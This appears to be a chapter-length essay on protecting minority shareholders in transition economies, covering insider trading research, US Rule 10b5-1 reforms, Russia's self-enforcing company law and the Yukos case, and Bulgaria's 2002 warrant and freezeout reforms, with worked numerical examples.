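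The commission made every broker and investment company apply for a new license. In February 1999 it fined more than 800 companies that had not published the required information, and the IMF reported that compliance then improved dramatically. But the commission could only draft regulations, and the finance ministry had to adopt them. Shareholders still had to rely on the courts to enforce their rights under the commercial code, even though a regulator was supposed to substitute for weak courts.

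The first successful sale of new shares to the public came in June 2004, when the drug maker Zentiva listed in Prague, six years after the commission opened. *The failings of legal centralism for helping stock markets in transition* (Stringham and Boettke, 2006) concludes that the extra oversight burdened the market without noticeable benefit. The long wait is evidence against the idea that a commission quickly brings companies to market. It is weaker evidence that commissions are useless, since this one lacked important powers and investors had just lived through years of theft. The Czech National Bank took over the commission's work in 2006.

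### Poland's scandal of 2018

In 2006 Poland merged its securities commission into a broader financial regulator, the Financial Supervision Authority (KNF). The prime minister appoints its chair. In September 2018 the index company FTSE Russell promoted Poland from an emerging to a developed market, making it the first former communist country in the region with that status.

That November the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* published a secret recording of the KNF's chair, Marek Chrzanowski. Leszek Czarnecki, who controlled Getin Noble Bank, had made it at a meeting in March. Czarnecki said Chrzanowski had offered his troubled bank favorable treatment if it hired a particular lawyer, for a fee equal to 1% of the bank's value, or about 40 million zlotys ($10 million). According to Czarnecki, Chrzanowski wrote the 1% on a piece of paper, so it is not on the recording. Chrzanowski denied wrongdoing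 but resigned the same day, and the authorities arrested him two weeks later.

Critics were already asking why the regulator, the KNF, had not acted sooner over GetBack, a debt collector that had listed on the Warsaw exchange in 2017 and collapsed the following spring. Thousands of private investors had bought its bonds.

These events are weak evidence about the commission of the 1990s, which was a different body with different leaders. They are more relevant to the model of Glaeser and colleagues, which allows for a regulator captured by the industry, who gains by finding nothing and therefore lets everyone go. Czarnecki's allegation, if true, describes an official who profits from the threat of punishment without carrying it out. A regulator who can act against a firm without first going to court, as the old commission did against Bank Śląski's broker, can profit more from such threats.

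## Insider trading bans and their enforcement

Insider trading means buying or selling a company's shares based on important information that is not yet public. An insider can use it to take value from other investors without the company entering into any transaction. The trader may be the controlling shareholder, an executive, or a banker or lawyer who has heard about a deal.

### How outsiders lose

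Suppose Buyer's shares trade at $40, and James learns that the company has won a contract that will lift them to $50. He buys 100,000 shares before the announcement and makes $1 million. The other investors hold 100,000 fewer shares when the price rises, so as a group they are $1 million worse off. But nobody can say which of them lost. An investor who sold to James might have sold anyway, in which case the loser is whoever would otherwise have bought those shares.

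James can also trade ahead of bad news by selling some of his shares in Buyer before the overpriced truck deal becomes public. This passes part of his loss on the deal to the people who buy the shares.

Insider trading costs even investors who never trade with an insider. Suppose next week's news will make a share worth either $50 or $40, with equal odds, so it is worth $45 today. One order in five comes from an insider who knows the news, and the dealer who quotes prices can't tell which. If he sells at $46, he loses $4 on a share sold to an insider and earns an average of $1 on each of the four sold to other people, so he breaks even. Likewise, he will pay only $44 for a share. Ordinary investors therefore lose an average of $1 a share whenever they trade, and a company selling new shares has to accept a lower price.

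The usual protections against conflicted contracts don't help much against insider trading. Insiders don't seek approval for their trades, so directors and minority shareholders have nothing to vote on, and the company has usually lost nothing it could sue for. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded in 2000 that public enforcement works best when victims don't know who harmed them, as is typical of insider trading.

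### The first prosecution

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) surveyed stock markets in 103 countries to find out whether the law banned insider trading and whether the authorities had ever prosecuted anyone for it.

| | Before 1990 | End of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a ban | 34 | 87 |
| Countries with at least one prosecution | 9 | 38 |

The United States passed its law in 1934 and first enforced it against insider trading in 1961. Germany banned the practice only in 1994 and brought a case the next year. Mexico had banned it since 1975 but had prosecuted nobody.

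The researchers also tested whether bans lowered the cost of equity, the return investors require for holding shares. Because this can't be observed directly, they used monthly share returns in 55 countries between 1969 and 1998. They removed the part of each country's return that compensated investors for risk. For countries open to trade, they measured risk mainly by how closely the local market moved with the world market, and for closed countries, mainly by how much the local market fluctuated. They then checked whether the remaining return changed after a ban or a first prosecution, allowing for exchange rates, how easily shares could be traded, and the opening of the market to foreigners.

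Passing a ban on insider trading did not reliably change a country's cost of equity. After the first prosecution, however, the cost of equity fell by 0.56 percentage points a month, or nearly 7 points a year. Estimates based on dividend yields and on countries' credit ratings also linked the fall to enforcement.

A seven-point drop in the return investors require is a huge effect. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $50 if investors require a 20% return and about $77 if they require 13%. It is hard to believe that one prosecution could raise the value of a stock market by half. Bhattacharya and Daouk point out that the effect came mainly from emerging markets, where shares had returned 18% to 28% a year, but they accept that their estimate may be too high.

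One problem is that the study had to estimate the return investors required from the return they earned. A crash lowers earned returns and so looks like a fall in the cost of equity, even though frightened investors may be demanding more. Of the 35 countries in the sample that had prosecuted anyone, 23 first did so between 1993 and 1998, and many emerging markets fell sharply at the end of that period. Ending the data in 1995 reduced the estimate by only half a point, but it also excluded the evidence from the 15 countries whose first case came in 1995 or later.

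Many of these countries were also privatizing companies and rewriting their financial laws in the same years. The study controls for the opening of markets to foreigners, but not for every other reform a government might have made at the same time.

A first prosecution is also a crude measure of enforcement. Poland and the Czech Republic both brought their first cases in 1993, so the Czech Republic counts as an enforcing country through the years when fund managers were stripping assets from its companies. New Zealand, one of the least corrupt countries in the sample, counts as not enforcing its ban. The measure leaves out settlements, fines and every case after the first. It also misses any country that has had no prosecutions because people expect to be caught and so obey the ban.

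### When an unenforced ban does harm

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*, argued that an unenforced ban on insider trading can be worse than none. They compared it to an unenforced gun ban. They reasoned that everyone is better off if nobody has a gun than if everybody does, but if the state doesn't enforce the ban, law-abiding people give up their guns and have no protection from armed criminals.

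The argument depends on two conditions. The law must forbid something that protects the person who does it while harming others even more, and some people must obey the law even if nobody enforces it. A ban on pollution doesn't meet the first condition, because a factory doesn't protect itself from others' smoke by producing its own.

The application to insider trading assumes that insiders start with imperfect information and can pay to improve it. In the dealer example, suppose one trader in five is still an insider, but insiders have only a hint about next week's news, and the hint is right 60% of the time. An insider can pay $6 to learn the truth.

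| | Insiders who trade | How often they are right | Dealer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced ban | None | – | $45.00 |
| No ban | 1 trader in 5 | 60% | $44.80 |
| Unenforced ban that half of insiders obey | 1 trader in 9 | 100% | $44.44 |

Suppose each insider has only a hint of what a company's shares are worth and can pay $6 to learn their true value. Without a ban on insider trading, each insider trades one share. Knowing the true value would add only $4 to the profit on that share, so no one pays to learn it. If a ban is unenforced and half the insiders obey it, the rest face less competition and trade two shares each. Knowing the true value now adds $8 to their profit, so they pay to learn it. Fewer insiders trade, but those who do are never wrong about the value, and the company gets less for its shares than it would without a ban. With these numbers, the ban backfires once more than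 one insider in six ignores it.

The model assumes that the lawbreakers double their trades but doesn't derive this, which is its weak point. If they still traded one share each, learning the truth would be worth $4 to them with or without a ban. They would keep trading on hints, and an unenforced ban would do some good because fewer people would trade on those hints. Insiders plausibly trade more when they have fewer rivals, but the model doesn't show that they would trade enough to make the research worthwhile.

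The study tested the prediction on the same 55 countries. This time it also estimated what led countries to pass and enforce bans, because a rising cost of equity might have prompted the law. An unenforced ban was associated with a higher cost of equity in emerging markets and had no reliable effect in developed ones. Shares became harder to trade in both groups.

In theory, the harm from an unenforced law should depend on how many people ignore it, which is difficult to measure. The result held when the researchers used emerging-market status, corruption or capital controls as a proxy for this number. It disappeared when they used foreign ownership, shareholder rights or survey answers about trust, although they had data on the last two from only a single date. They conclude only that corrupt countries shouldn't ban insider trading until they have people able to enforce the ban.

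### Later tests

In a 2005 study of takeovers in 52 countries, Arturo Bris found that insider trading became more common and more profitable after a country first enforced its ban, but that harsher laws deterred it. One of his explanations, similar to the 2009 model, is that the insiders who remain after a prosecution have less competition. American evidence is partly consistent with his findings. Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, used records from 530 SEC investigations and found that when expected penalties rose, insiders traded less aggressively and saved their trading for more valuable tips.

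*The impact of stringent insider trading laws and institutional quality* covers 44 countries over a more recent period, 2001 to 2015. Strict laws, in combination with good institutions and foreign investment, were associated with a lower cost of capital. This fits both of Bhattacharya and Daouk's papers, though it measures how strict the laws were rather than repeating the test on first prosecutions. *Strong Financial Laws Without Strong Enforcement*, Humphery-Jenner's study of China, separates the effect of a new law's design from that of its implementation. He found that strong law combined with weak regulation might worsen market conditions.

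Other work casts doubt on the usual explanation of how insider trading raises the cost of equity. If investors demand extra return for the risk of trading against someone better informed, shares with more of that risk should earn higher returns. *Does PIN affect equity prices around the world?* found no such pattern among 30,095 companies in 47 countries. Either the usual measures of informed trading are poor, or enforcement lowers the cost of equity in some other way, for example by making shares easier to sell or by persuading investors that the government is now serious about fraud in general.

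Art Durnev and Amrita Nain found that restrictions on insider trading made companies' earnings more opaque in countries where controllers could easily take value from the company. Controllers who could no longer profit from trading probably took value in other ways and so had more to hide. A ban on insider trading may therefore do little for minority shareholders if the rules on related-party transactions are weak.

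### The case for letting insiders trade

The American law professor Henry Manne defended insider trading in a 1966 book. His two main arguments were that insiders who buy before good news move the share price toward its true value sooner, and that trading profits reward people who create valuable news, which a fixed salary does not. Manne's followers add that a company whose shareholders dislike the practice can forbid it in its own contracts. Drawing on the first argument, Milton Friedman said "You want more insider trading, not less" in a 2002 interview quoted in Durnev and Nain's *Insider Trading Regulation*.

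Insider trading can move information into share prices before companies announce it. Bhattacharya, Daouk and two colleagues found in 2000 that Mexican share prices in the 1990s barely moved when companies announced news, apparently because insiders had already traded on it. But disclosure would have put the same information into prices without costing outsiders anything, and insiders who can trade have a reason to delay disclosure until they have finished.

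A ban could even make prices more accurate, because outside analysts have more reason to study a company when insiders can't beat them to every profit. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness* (Fernandes and Ferreira, 2009) examined 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, measuring informativeness by how much each share's price moved independently of the market. After a country's first prosecution for insider trading, prices became more informative in developed markets. Informativeness did not change significantly in emerging markets, where the information outsiders added did little more than replace what insiders had supplied. Manne's argument that insider trading makes prices more accurate is therefore strongest in emerging markets, where insiders can also steal most easily.

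David Denis and Jin Xu found in 2013 that executives earned more, and received more of their pay in shares and options, in countries with stronger restrictions on insider trading. Pay also rose after a country first enforced its ban. This suggests Manne was right that trading profits had been part of executives' compensation. Unlike trading profits, though, a salary is visible to shareholders, who can object to it. Trading profits also go to anyone who hears the news, even people who had no part in it, and an executive can make as much by selling before a failure as by buying before a success.

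The argument for leaving insider trading restrictions to contract is weakest in a company with a controlling shareholder. James, for example, would decide whether Buyer should forbid him to trade.

Lambert, writing for the Cato Institute, proposes a compromise in which insiders could trade on bad news but not on good news. He argues that overpriced shares do more damage than underpriced ones and that insiders are best able to recognize when shares are overpriced. Whatever its merits in a widely held company, this rule would make it legal for a controlling shareholder who has cheated his company to sell his shares before the other shareholders find out.

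### Catching insiders

Regulators catch only some insider trading, and the cases they catch are probably not typical. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) collected 453 American prosecutions involving mergers and earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. They estimated what makes insider trading likely and what makes the authorities notice it in a single model, to infer how many cases went undetected. They concluded that insiders traded ahead of about one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, and that the authorities caught about 15% of these cases.

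If the chance of detection is about 15%, a trader who must give back his profit when caught can expect to lose money only if he also pays a penalty of more than about 5.7 times that profit. American law caps the civil penalty at three times the profit, so deterring a trader who knows the odds also requires the threat of prison. For trading ahead of earnings announcements, the estimated chance of detection had reached 30% by 2016, which would lower the necessary penalty to about 2.3 times the profit.

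Detection rose as the SEC's resources grew and after it began paying whistleblowers in 2010, and insider trading became less common in the same years. Patel and Putniņš credit the whistleblower program. But the program covers every American company at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Insider trading may also fall after a crackdown simply because the crackdown came at an unusual peak, according to a post on an NYU blog.

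The boundary of the offense is also uncertain. An executive who learns that his company is about to be bought can trade in a competitor's shares, which often rise on the same news. According to Oxford Law Blogs, American law leaves this "shadow trading" almost entirely to companies' own compliance manuals. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for such a trade, partly because his employer's policy forbade it.

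### American rules since 2022

Executives often receive much of their pay in shares and have to sell some of them eventually. Since 2000, SEC Rule 10b5-1 has protected insiders who trade under a plan they adopted before they had private information. The plan fixes the trades in advance or hands the decisions to someone else. But the rule required no delay, according to Davis Polk, so an insider could adopt a plan one day and start selling the next.

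In 2021, Terren Peizer, the executive chairman and largest shareholder of the health company Ontrak, set up prearranged plans to sell his shares when he knew the company was at risk of losing its biggest customer. Prosecutors said he avoided losses of more than $12.5 million. A jury convicted him in 2024, in the first American criminal insider trading case based entirely on such plans, which are known as Rule 10b5-1 plans.

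Under the changes the SEC (2022) adopted that December, directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting or altering a trading plan before trading under it. If two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter is later, they must wait until then, up to 120 days. By that time, most of what the insider knew when signing the plan should be public. The SEC had proposed 120 days for all directors and officers.

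Sullivan & Cromwell says insiders must also certify in writing that they are not using private information, can't run overlapping trading plans, and can use a single-trade plan only once in twelve months. The reports insiders file on their trades also changed on 1 April 2023, according to Proskauer's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements*.

The waiting period, which guards against hastily written trading plans, doesn't apply to companies trading in their own shares, although general insider trading law does. This exemption matters when a company has a controller. If Buyer buys back shares cheaply before good news, the shareholders who sell lose, and more than 60% of the gain goes to James, even though he hasn't traded.

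Reporting duties now also apply to insiders of foreign companies listed in the United States. Directors, officers and 10% shareholders of American companies must report their trades to the SEC, normally within two business days. If they buy and sell within six months, they must give any profit to the company, whether or not they had private information. Goodwin's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Implement Section 16 Filing Requirements* (2026) explains that insiders of listed foreign companies were exempt from all these requirements until President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act on 18 December 2025. Walsh and Zepralka's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Requiring Section 16(a) Reporting for Officers and Directors* (2026) reports that the SEC adopted its rules on 27 February and went no further than the act required. The first filings were due on 18 March.

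The act only requires foreign directors and officers to report their trades. According to Orrick's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Implementing the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act* (2026), they can still keep profits from trades made within six months of each other and bet against their own company's shares. The duty to report also doesn't cover shareholders who own 10% or more but hold no office. A family that controls a foreign company through its votes, without a seat on the board, has to disclose a stake above 5% under older rules but doesn't have to report each trade.

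## Company law designed for countries with weak courts

Poland made up for weak courts with an active securities regulator. Russia's courts were weaker still, and its reformers tried to write a company law that would depend as little as possible on judges. Two American law professors, Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, helped them draft the law on joint-stock companies, which took effect in January 1996. *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (Black and Kraakman 1996) presents the model statute behind it. The paper argues that emerging economies should not copy the statutes of rich countries, because most companies in emerging economies have a controller, and the courts, markets and business customs that restrain controllers elsewhere are weak there.

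Their statute was meant to let large outside shareholders protect themselves with minimal help from courts. It gave them votes, board seats and options to buy or sell shares. It also relied more on rules that anyone can check than on standards that a judge has to interpret. For example, if a deal with James worth more than 2% of Buyer's assets needs the votes of disinterested shareholders, the judge only has to check whether they voted.

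### A seat on the board

In an ordinary election, each share carries one vote for each seat, so James, who owns 60% of Buyer, fills all five seats. Under cumulative voting, a shareholder can put all five votes from each share on one candidate.

Suppose shareholders vote *S* shares to fill *D* seats, and an outsider owns *N* of those shares. She gives a single candidate all her votes, *D* × *N*. The other shareholders have *D* × (*S* − *N*) votes, and to shut her candidate out they must spread them over *D* rivals, which gives each rival *S* − *N*. Her candidate wins if *D* × *N* is greater than *S* − *N*, or

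*N* > *S* / (*D* + 1)

Under cumulative voting, a shareholder can be sure of electing *n* directors if she holds more than *n* times the number of shares voted, divided by one more than the number of seats. If a company has 100 shares and five board seats, and everyone votes, one seat takes 17 shares and two take 34, so minority shareholders with 40 shares can elect two directors. If the owners of only 24 of those 40 shares vote, while the majority votes all 60 of its shares, one seat takes 15 shares and two take 29, so the minority can elect only one.

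Under cumulative voting, a controller can make it harder for outside shareholders to elect a director by shrinking the board. An outsider needs just over 25% of the votes to win one of three seats, but just over 10% to win one of nine. The Russian law therefore required cumulative voting and at least seven directors in companies with more than 1,000 shareholders, and at least nine directors in those with more than 10,000. It also let shareholders remove directors only by dismissing the whole board, because a controller could otherwise have removed the minority's directors the day after their election.

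Two directors out of five can't outvote James's three, but they can read the company's papers and warn other shareholders. They also gain power over conflicted deals, because Black and Kraakman's model requires both the board and the shareholders to approve them. In large Russian companies, independent directors with no interest in the deal had to approve it, and if it exceeded 2% of the company's assets, the disinterested shareholders had to approve it too.

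### The right to buy new shares

A controller can also take value by having the company issue him cheap shares, which requires no contract between the company and his other firms. Suppose Buyer has 100 shares worth $10 each, of which James owns 60 and one outsider owns 40. James has Buyer issue 100 more shares at $5 and buys them all. Buyer is now worth its original $1,000 plus the $500 he paid, or $7.50 a share. The outsider's 40 shares have fallen from $400 to $300. James has gained $250 on his new shares and lost $150 on his old ones, so he is $100 better off.

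A pre-emptive right lets existing shareholders buy new shares in proportion to what they already own, before anyone else can.

| | Shares she ends up with | Value of her shares | Cash paid or received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the issue | 40 | $400 | – | $400 |
| James buys all the new shares | 40 | $300 | – | $300 |
| She buys 40 at $5 | 80 | $600 | −$200 | $400 |
| She sells her right to buy them | 40 | $300 | +$100 | $400 |

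If all shareholders buy new shares in proportion to their existing holdings, the issue price doesn't matter. Whether the price is $1 or $9, the outsider is left no better or worse off, so no judge has to decide what a share of Buyer is worth.

But she needs $200 in cash, and many people who received their shares in a privatization had none. If she can sell her rights, as in the last row of the table, a buyer should pay up to $2.50 for each, the difference between what a new share costs and what it will be worth. That price depends on having several bidders, since James could offer a few cents if he were the only one.

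### The right to sell back

The last device in the model lets a shareholder leave at a fair price when the controller pushes through a drastic change. In Russia, shareholders who had not supported a merger or the sale of more than half the company's assets could make the company buy their shares at market value. Anyone who acquired 30% of a large company also had to offer to buy out the other shareholders, although the shareholders could vote to waive this requirement.

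Suppose Buyer sells assets worth $800 to James's private firm for $500. If the outsider can sell her 40 shares back to Buyer at the old price of $10 each, Buyer pays her $400 and has $300 left. James has taken $300 through his firm, but his 60 shares have fallen from $600 to $300, so he gains nothing.

The Russian law, however, capped what a company could spend on such purchases at 10% of its net assets. If the cap in this example is $100, the outsider can sell only ten shares. James then makes $100, compared with $120 if the outsider had no right to sell. The cap protects creditors and keeps companies from running out of cash, but it also means that the right to sell offers little protection against a large theft.

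The right to sell back depends more than the other devices on someone setting a fair price. If the old market price already reflects years of theft, or if James has manipulated it, a shareholder who sells at that price still bears the loss.

### What happened in Russia

Russia had privatized most of its large companies before the law took effect. Citizens and employees exchanged vouchers for shares at auctions, and managers usually ended up in control. From 1995 the government passed some of the biggest companies to a few well-connected businessmen at very low prices.

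In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Kraakman, Black and Anna Tarassova, who had worked on the law together, write that they had hoped private owners would revive these companies. They concluded that rapid privatization of large companies leads to massive self-dealing unless a country can already control it, and that a country leaving central planning almost never can.

The drafters also explain why the market didn't replace bad owners with good ones. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under honest management, so a 60% stake is worth $60 million to an honest buyer. A looter who could strip out $70 million before the company collapsed would outbid that buyer, even though $30 million of value would disappear. Honest buyers also could not check a company's condition, and risked having the government seize what they built.

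The oil company Yukos is their main example. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, acquired it in 1995. Black and his co-authors report that its 1996 accounts showed revenue of $8.60 a barrel, about $4 less than it should have been, so he was skimming more than 30 cents of every dollar. Workers went unpaid and Yukos defaulted on its taxes. The vote on conflicted deals should have given outside shareholders a say over oil sales to the controller's own companies, but it applies only if someone can show that the buyer belongs to the controller. That is very hard to show when the buyer is a trading firm registered offshore in a nominee's name.

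In 1999, when it could no longer act unnoticed, Yukos wanted its production subsidiaries to issue large numbers of new shares to little-known offshore companies. This required three-quarters of the votes cast at each subsidiary. Yukos had slightly more than half of the votes, and outside investors had enough to block the plan. Just before the meetings, a judge ruled that these investors had breached competition law by acting in concert. The ruling kept them from voting, and the proposals passed. Dmitry Vasiliev, the head of the securities commission, tried to investigate but got little help from the rest of the government, and he resigned that October.

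Other insiders tampered with the list of shareholders. In 1994, an aluminum smelter in Krasnoyarsk deleted a 20% stake from its register. The 1996 law required companies with more than 500 shareholders to hand the register to a specialized firm, but let them choose the firm.

Some insiders found gaps in the rules. One method was the reverse split, which replaces many old shares with a single new one. Buyer could legally exchange every 60 old shares for one new share, which would leave James with one share and the outsider with two-thirds of a share, and then buy her fraction for cash without her consent. The pre-emptive right also had gaps. It applied only to shares sold for cash, and a shareholders' meeting could suspend it. Amendments that took effect in 2002 let shareholders keep fractions of a share and gave those who opposed a private placement the right to buy their portion of it.

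### What still worked

The devices had some effect. In the Yukos case, Khodorkovsky needed a judge because he could not ignore the outsiders' votes. The supermajority rule forced him to break the law in public, and the scandal hurt him with foreign investors. A year earlier, the securities commission had blocked an issue of cheap convertible bonds by another oil company, Sidanco, after its outside shareholders protested.

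Cumulative voting was probably the most effective provision, because it put outsiders on the boards of several of Russia's largest companies. In 2000, minority investors elected Boris Fyodorov, a former finance minister, to the board of the gas monopoly Gazprom. The board had eleven seats, so he needed just over 8% of the votes. He pressed for an inquiry into Gazprom's dealings with Itera, a gas trader that critics linked to Gazprom's managers. The government replaced the chief executive in 2001, so the changes that followed were not all due to Fyodorov, but without his seat he would have had no access to the board's papers.

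Nobody has measured the overall effect of the 1996 law. Most of the evidence comes from notorious cases collected by its drafters, which reveal little about deals that managers abandoned because they thought a vote was too risky. Russia has since moved away from the original design. Since 2017, companies have had to give notice of a conflicted deal, but the deal needs advance approval only if a director, the chief executive or a holder of 1% of the shares asks for it.

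### Bulgaria before 2002

Bulgaria offers better evidence because economists could compare the same companies before and after a change of law. It distributed shares in 1,040 companies through a mass privatization and listed them all on the stock exchange in 1998. Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010) followed 822 of them in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*. By the end of 2001, 492 had left the exchange, and most of those that stayed had a controlling shareholder.

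Insiders had two main methods. The first was to issue shares below their value. Shareholders had a legal pre-emptive right, but they got little notice and could not sell the right, and the authorities often did not enforce the notice rules. The only limit on the price was the share's nominal value, usually 1 lev. Shares in the drug maker Sofarma traded at about 13 leva in December 2000, when the company announced an issue at 1 lev that multiplied the number of shares by more than six. At those prices, a shareholder who bought none of the new shares would have been left with shares worth about 2.90 leva each.

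The second method was the freezeout, in which the controller forces the remaining shareholders to sell. The controller had to pay the average trading price of the previous three months. But if the shares had not traded for three months, the controller could take the company off the exchange without offering shareholders anything, and 386 of the 492 departures happened that way. Securities law no longer applied to the company after it left the exchange, and it did not have to send accounts to its shareholders.

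Where the shares did trade, insiders could manipulate the average price. At Himatech, a company that tripled its share count in 2001, the largest owner's stake rose from 27% to 66%. That August, a single large block traded at 1.10 leva while other trades were at 10 leva. The block made up 76% of three months' trading, so it cut the average to about 3.20 leva. The company left the exchange three weeks later. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev (2005), put the average freezeout offer at about 25% of what the shares were worth.

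The two methods reinforced each other. The outsider in Buyer who can pay $5 for new shares that will be worth $7.50 should do so, unless she expects James to force her out later at a low price. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he will freeze her out at $3 a share, 60% below its value, a new share is worth only about $4.13 to her on average, so she should not buy. With these figures, which match the study's own assumptions about Bulgaria, a pre-emptive right is worthless once the chance of such a freezeout is above about 56%. A country that protects shareholders against only one of the two methods may therefore get little benefit.

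### Bulgaria's new rules

A new government under the country's former king made better capital markets one of its priorities, and proposed the reform in December 2001. It changed several rules at once:

- A public company could issue shares only by giving every shareholder one warrant (a right to buy new shares) for each share held. Holders had at least a month to use the warrants or sell them on the stock exchange.
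- A shareholder who reached 50%, 67% or 90% of a company had to offer to buy everyone else's shares, and could take the company private only after reaching 90%.
- The price in such an offer had to be at least the three-month average, now without block trades, or a fair value based on forecasts of the company's cash flow and the prices of similar companies, whichever was higher.
- A majority of the minority had to approve a deal that took a company private, and so did the securities regulator.

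The law formally took effect in June 2002, but the regulator applied the freezeout rules from the start of the year.

Atanasov and colleagues estimated that minority shareholders bought practically none of each large share issue before the reform and about their full proportion afterwards. Seventy-nine companies that had already left the exchange are a useful check, because the new rules didn't apply to them. Their controllers went on squeezing out minority shareholders as before. The researchers knew of no Bulgarian company that had issued shares to raise money before 2002, but some did so afterwards.

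Freezeout offers changed as much:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in the sample | 10 | 21 |
| Offers raised after the first bid | 0 | 10 |
| Median premium over the market price | 0.1% | 42% |
| Average ratio of offer price to sales | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Market prices had been low because investors expected to lose their shares, so the premium understates the improvement. There were few offers, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance.

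### The effect on prices and profits

To see how investors reacted, Atanasov and colleagues estimated how likely each remaining company had been to dilute its shareholders or leave the exchange, based on features such as its size, debt and ownership. They then compared risky companies with safer ones using Tobin's q, the market value of a company relative to the book value of its assets. Tobin's q averaged 0.51 before the reform. In the first quarter of 2002, it rose by 40% to 80% more at the risky companies than at the safer ones, depending on how the researchers divided them.

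The same government abolished the tax on gains from listed shares and cut the top rate of profit tax from 40% to 22.5%. Both changes should have raised share prices, but they applied to safe companies too. Thin trading is a bigger weakness, because the typical share traded three times a year and some of these prices are based on very few trades.

Reported profits, however, fell at the risky companies relative to the safe ones. A one-standard-deviation difference in risk went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the return on assets, which averaged only 4%. The researchers think that controllers who could no longer take shares took cash instead, for example by selling the company's output cheaply to their own firms, but they can't rule out another cause. Their model shows why share prices could rise anyway. A share worth $10 under an honest controller is worth about $4.15 if shareholders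 expect dilution and a freezeout with the probabilities and discounts above, but $7.50 if the controller can only skim a quarter of the profits.

The reform also came too late to help shareholders in about 60% of the companies in the study, which had disappeared by the time it passed.

### Why Bulgaria did better

Bulgaria's rules were narrower than Russia's. They dealt with particular transactions and prescribed each step, which left controllers with fewer gaps to exploit. A breach was also easy to see, because every shareholder's account had to contain warrants and a national depository kept the ownership records. In Russia, a controller could influence the firm that kept his company's register.

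Russia and Bulgaria look much more alike where breaches were hard to see. Yukos sold its oil too cheaply, and Bulgarian profits fell after the reform. Shareholders can't vote down a conflicted contract if nobody recognizes the conflict, and a board seat or pre-emptive right doesn't show them who owns an offshore trader.

Timing also mattered. A Bulgarian controller could not complete a freezeout until the regulator had approved the price, so delay hurt him, whereas Russian outsiders usually had to ask a court to reverse something that had already happened. Bulgaria's success was therefore only partly due to self-enforcing law. The warrants fit Black and Kraakman's model closely, but the freezeout rules relied on officials who could value a company and would stand up to its owner. The study can't show how much the minority's vote would have achieved without those officials.

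Self-enforcing rules can work where judges are slow or know little about business, because they leave judges little to decide. But the Yukos ruling suggests that they can't work where a judge will cancel one side's votes to help the other. A country therefore first needs a share register that insiders can't alter and courts that will at least let the registered owners vote. Black and his co-authors concluded that these institutions should come before the privatization of large companies, or at least alongside it. They added that regulators also need some fraud cases to learn from, which is an argument for privatizing in stages.

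Other scholars put less weight on the law. *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller 2000) traces the failures to Russia's privatization, which gave insiders most of the shares and left companies with boundaries that made no economic sense. *Property Rights in Context* (Woodruff 2003) compares Russia with Poland and argues that company law secures property only if it suits the motives of the people who would invoke it. On that view, a Russian businessman who expected to gain more from taking over companies than from owning a minority stake had no reason to want strong minority rights. These accounts are compatible with the drafters' account. They also suggest that part of Bulgaria's advantage was political, since its new government wanted a working stock market and the country was negotiating to join the European Union.

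The devices also differ in how much they require of shareholders. Cumulative voting helps an investor with 10% of the votes, or several investors who can agree on a candidate, but not a pensioner with twenty shares. A vote on a conflicted deal requires someone to judge the terms. A tradable warrant requires the least, because its owner can protect herself by selling it to the highest bidder, without knowing what the company is worth or why it is issuing shares.

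## Protecting owners against a far more capable controller

Bulgaria's tradable warrants required less of owners than most protections against self-dealing do. For most others to work, owners or people acting for them may have to notice a deal, judge whether it is fair, act together, prove harm, and reach an enforcer the controller does not command.

Every protection depends on a court, regulator or registrar willing to act against the controller. Voting rights, for example, did not protect Yukos's outside investors when a Russian judge barred them from voting. The rest of this section assumes that enforcers are honest, which leaves the problem of a controller who understands the business far better than the owners, their advisers or the judge.

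### James and owners who cannot value a truck

Suppose James proposes that Buyer, a company worth $100 million, pay Seller $10 million for the trucks. If the trucks are worth $11 million to Buyer, the minority shareholders, who own 40% of the company, gain $400,000. If the trucks are worth only $7 million, the minority shareholders lose $1.2 million. James knows what the trucks are worth to Buyer, but the other owners cannot find out.

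The table shows what someone on the owners' side has to do for each protection to work as intended.

| Protection | Notice the deal | Judge the price | Act with others | Prove something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No, if Buyer reports it | Yes | Yes, to stop it | No |
| Minority vote | No, if Buyer asks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adviser's opinion | No, if the law requires one | The adviser does | Yes, to act on it | No |
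| Court, with the burden on James | Yes | The judge does | No | No, James proves fairness |
| Flat ban | Yes | No | No | That the deal took place |
| Equal payouts | Yes | No | No | That payments differed |
| Right to leave at a set price | Only what triggers it | No | No | No |

Even after disclosure, the owners can't tell whether this deal is a bad one. If they think half of such deals are bad, they expect Buyer to lose $1 million on average, and its shares fall by about 10 cents whether or not James is honest. Disclosure still helps if it reaches somebody who knows trucks, such as a rival dealer.

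A vote gives the owners more, because they can refuse. They gain $400,000 from a good deal and lose $1.2 million on a bad one, so they should approve only if they think more than three in four such deals are good. Otherwise they should reject every deal, which protects them completely but means they also miss the good ones. Israeli and Indian shareholders used their votes more selectively, but they faced ordinary controllers.

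James can rescue a good deal by offering terms that anyone can assess without expertise. For example, Seller could promise to buy the trucks back for $10 million within a year if the minority asks. That promise costs James little if the trucks are worth $11 million and a lot if they are worth $7 million.

Owners who rely on an adviser's opinion have to judge the adviser instead of the trucks. Suppose half the deals are good, and the adviser endorses 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 80% of the endorsed deals are good, and the owners should follow the advice. But if James knows how the adviser values trucks, he can design bad deals that the adviser will endorse. Once the adviser endorses more than about 27% of the bad deals, the owners do better to ignore the opinion and vote no.

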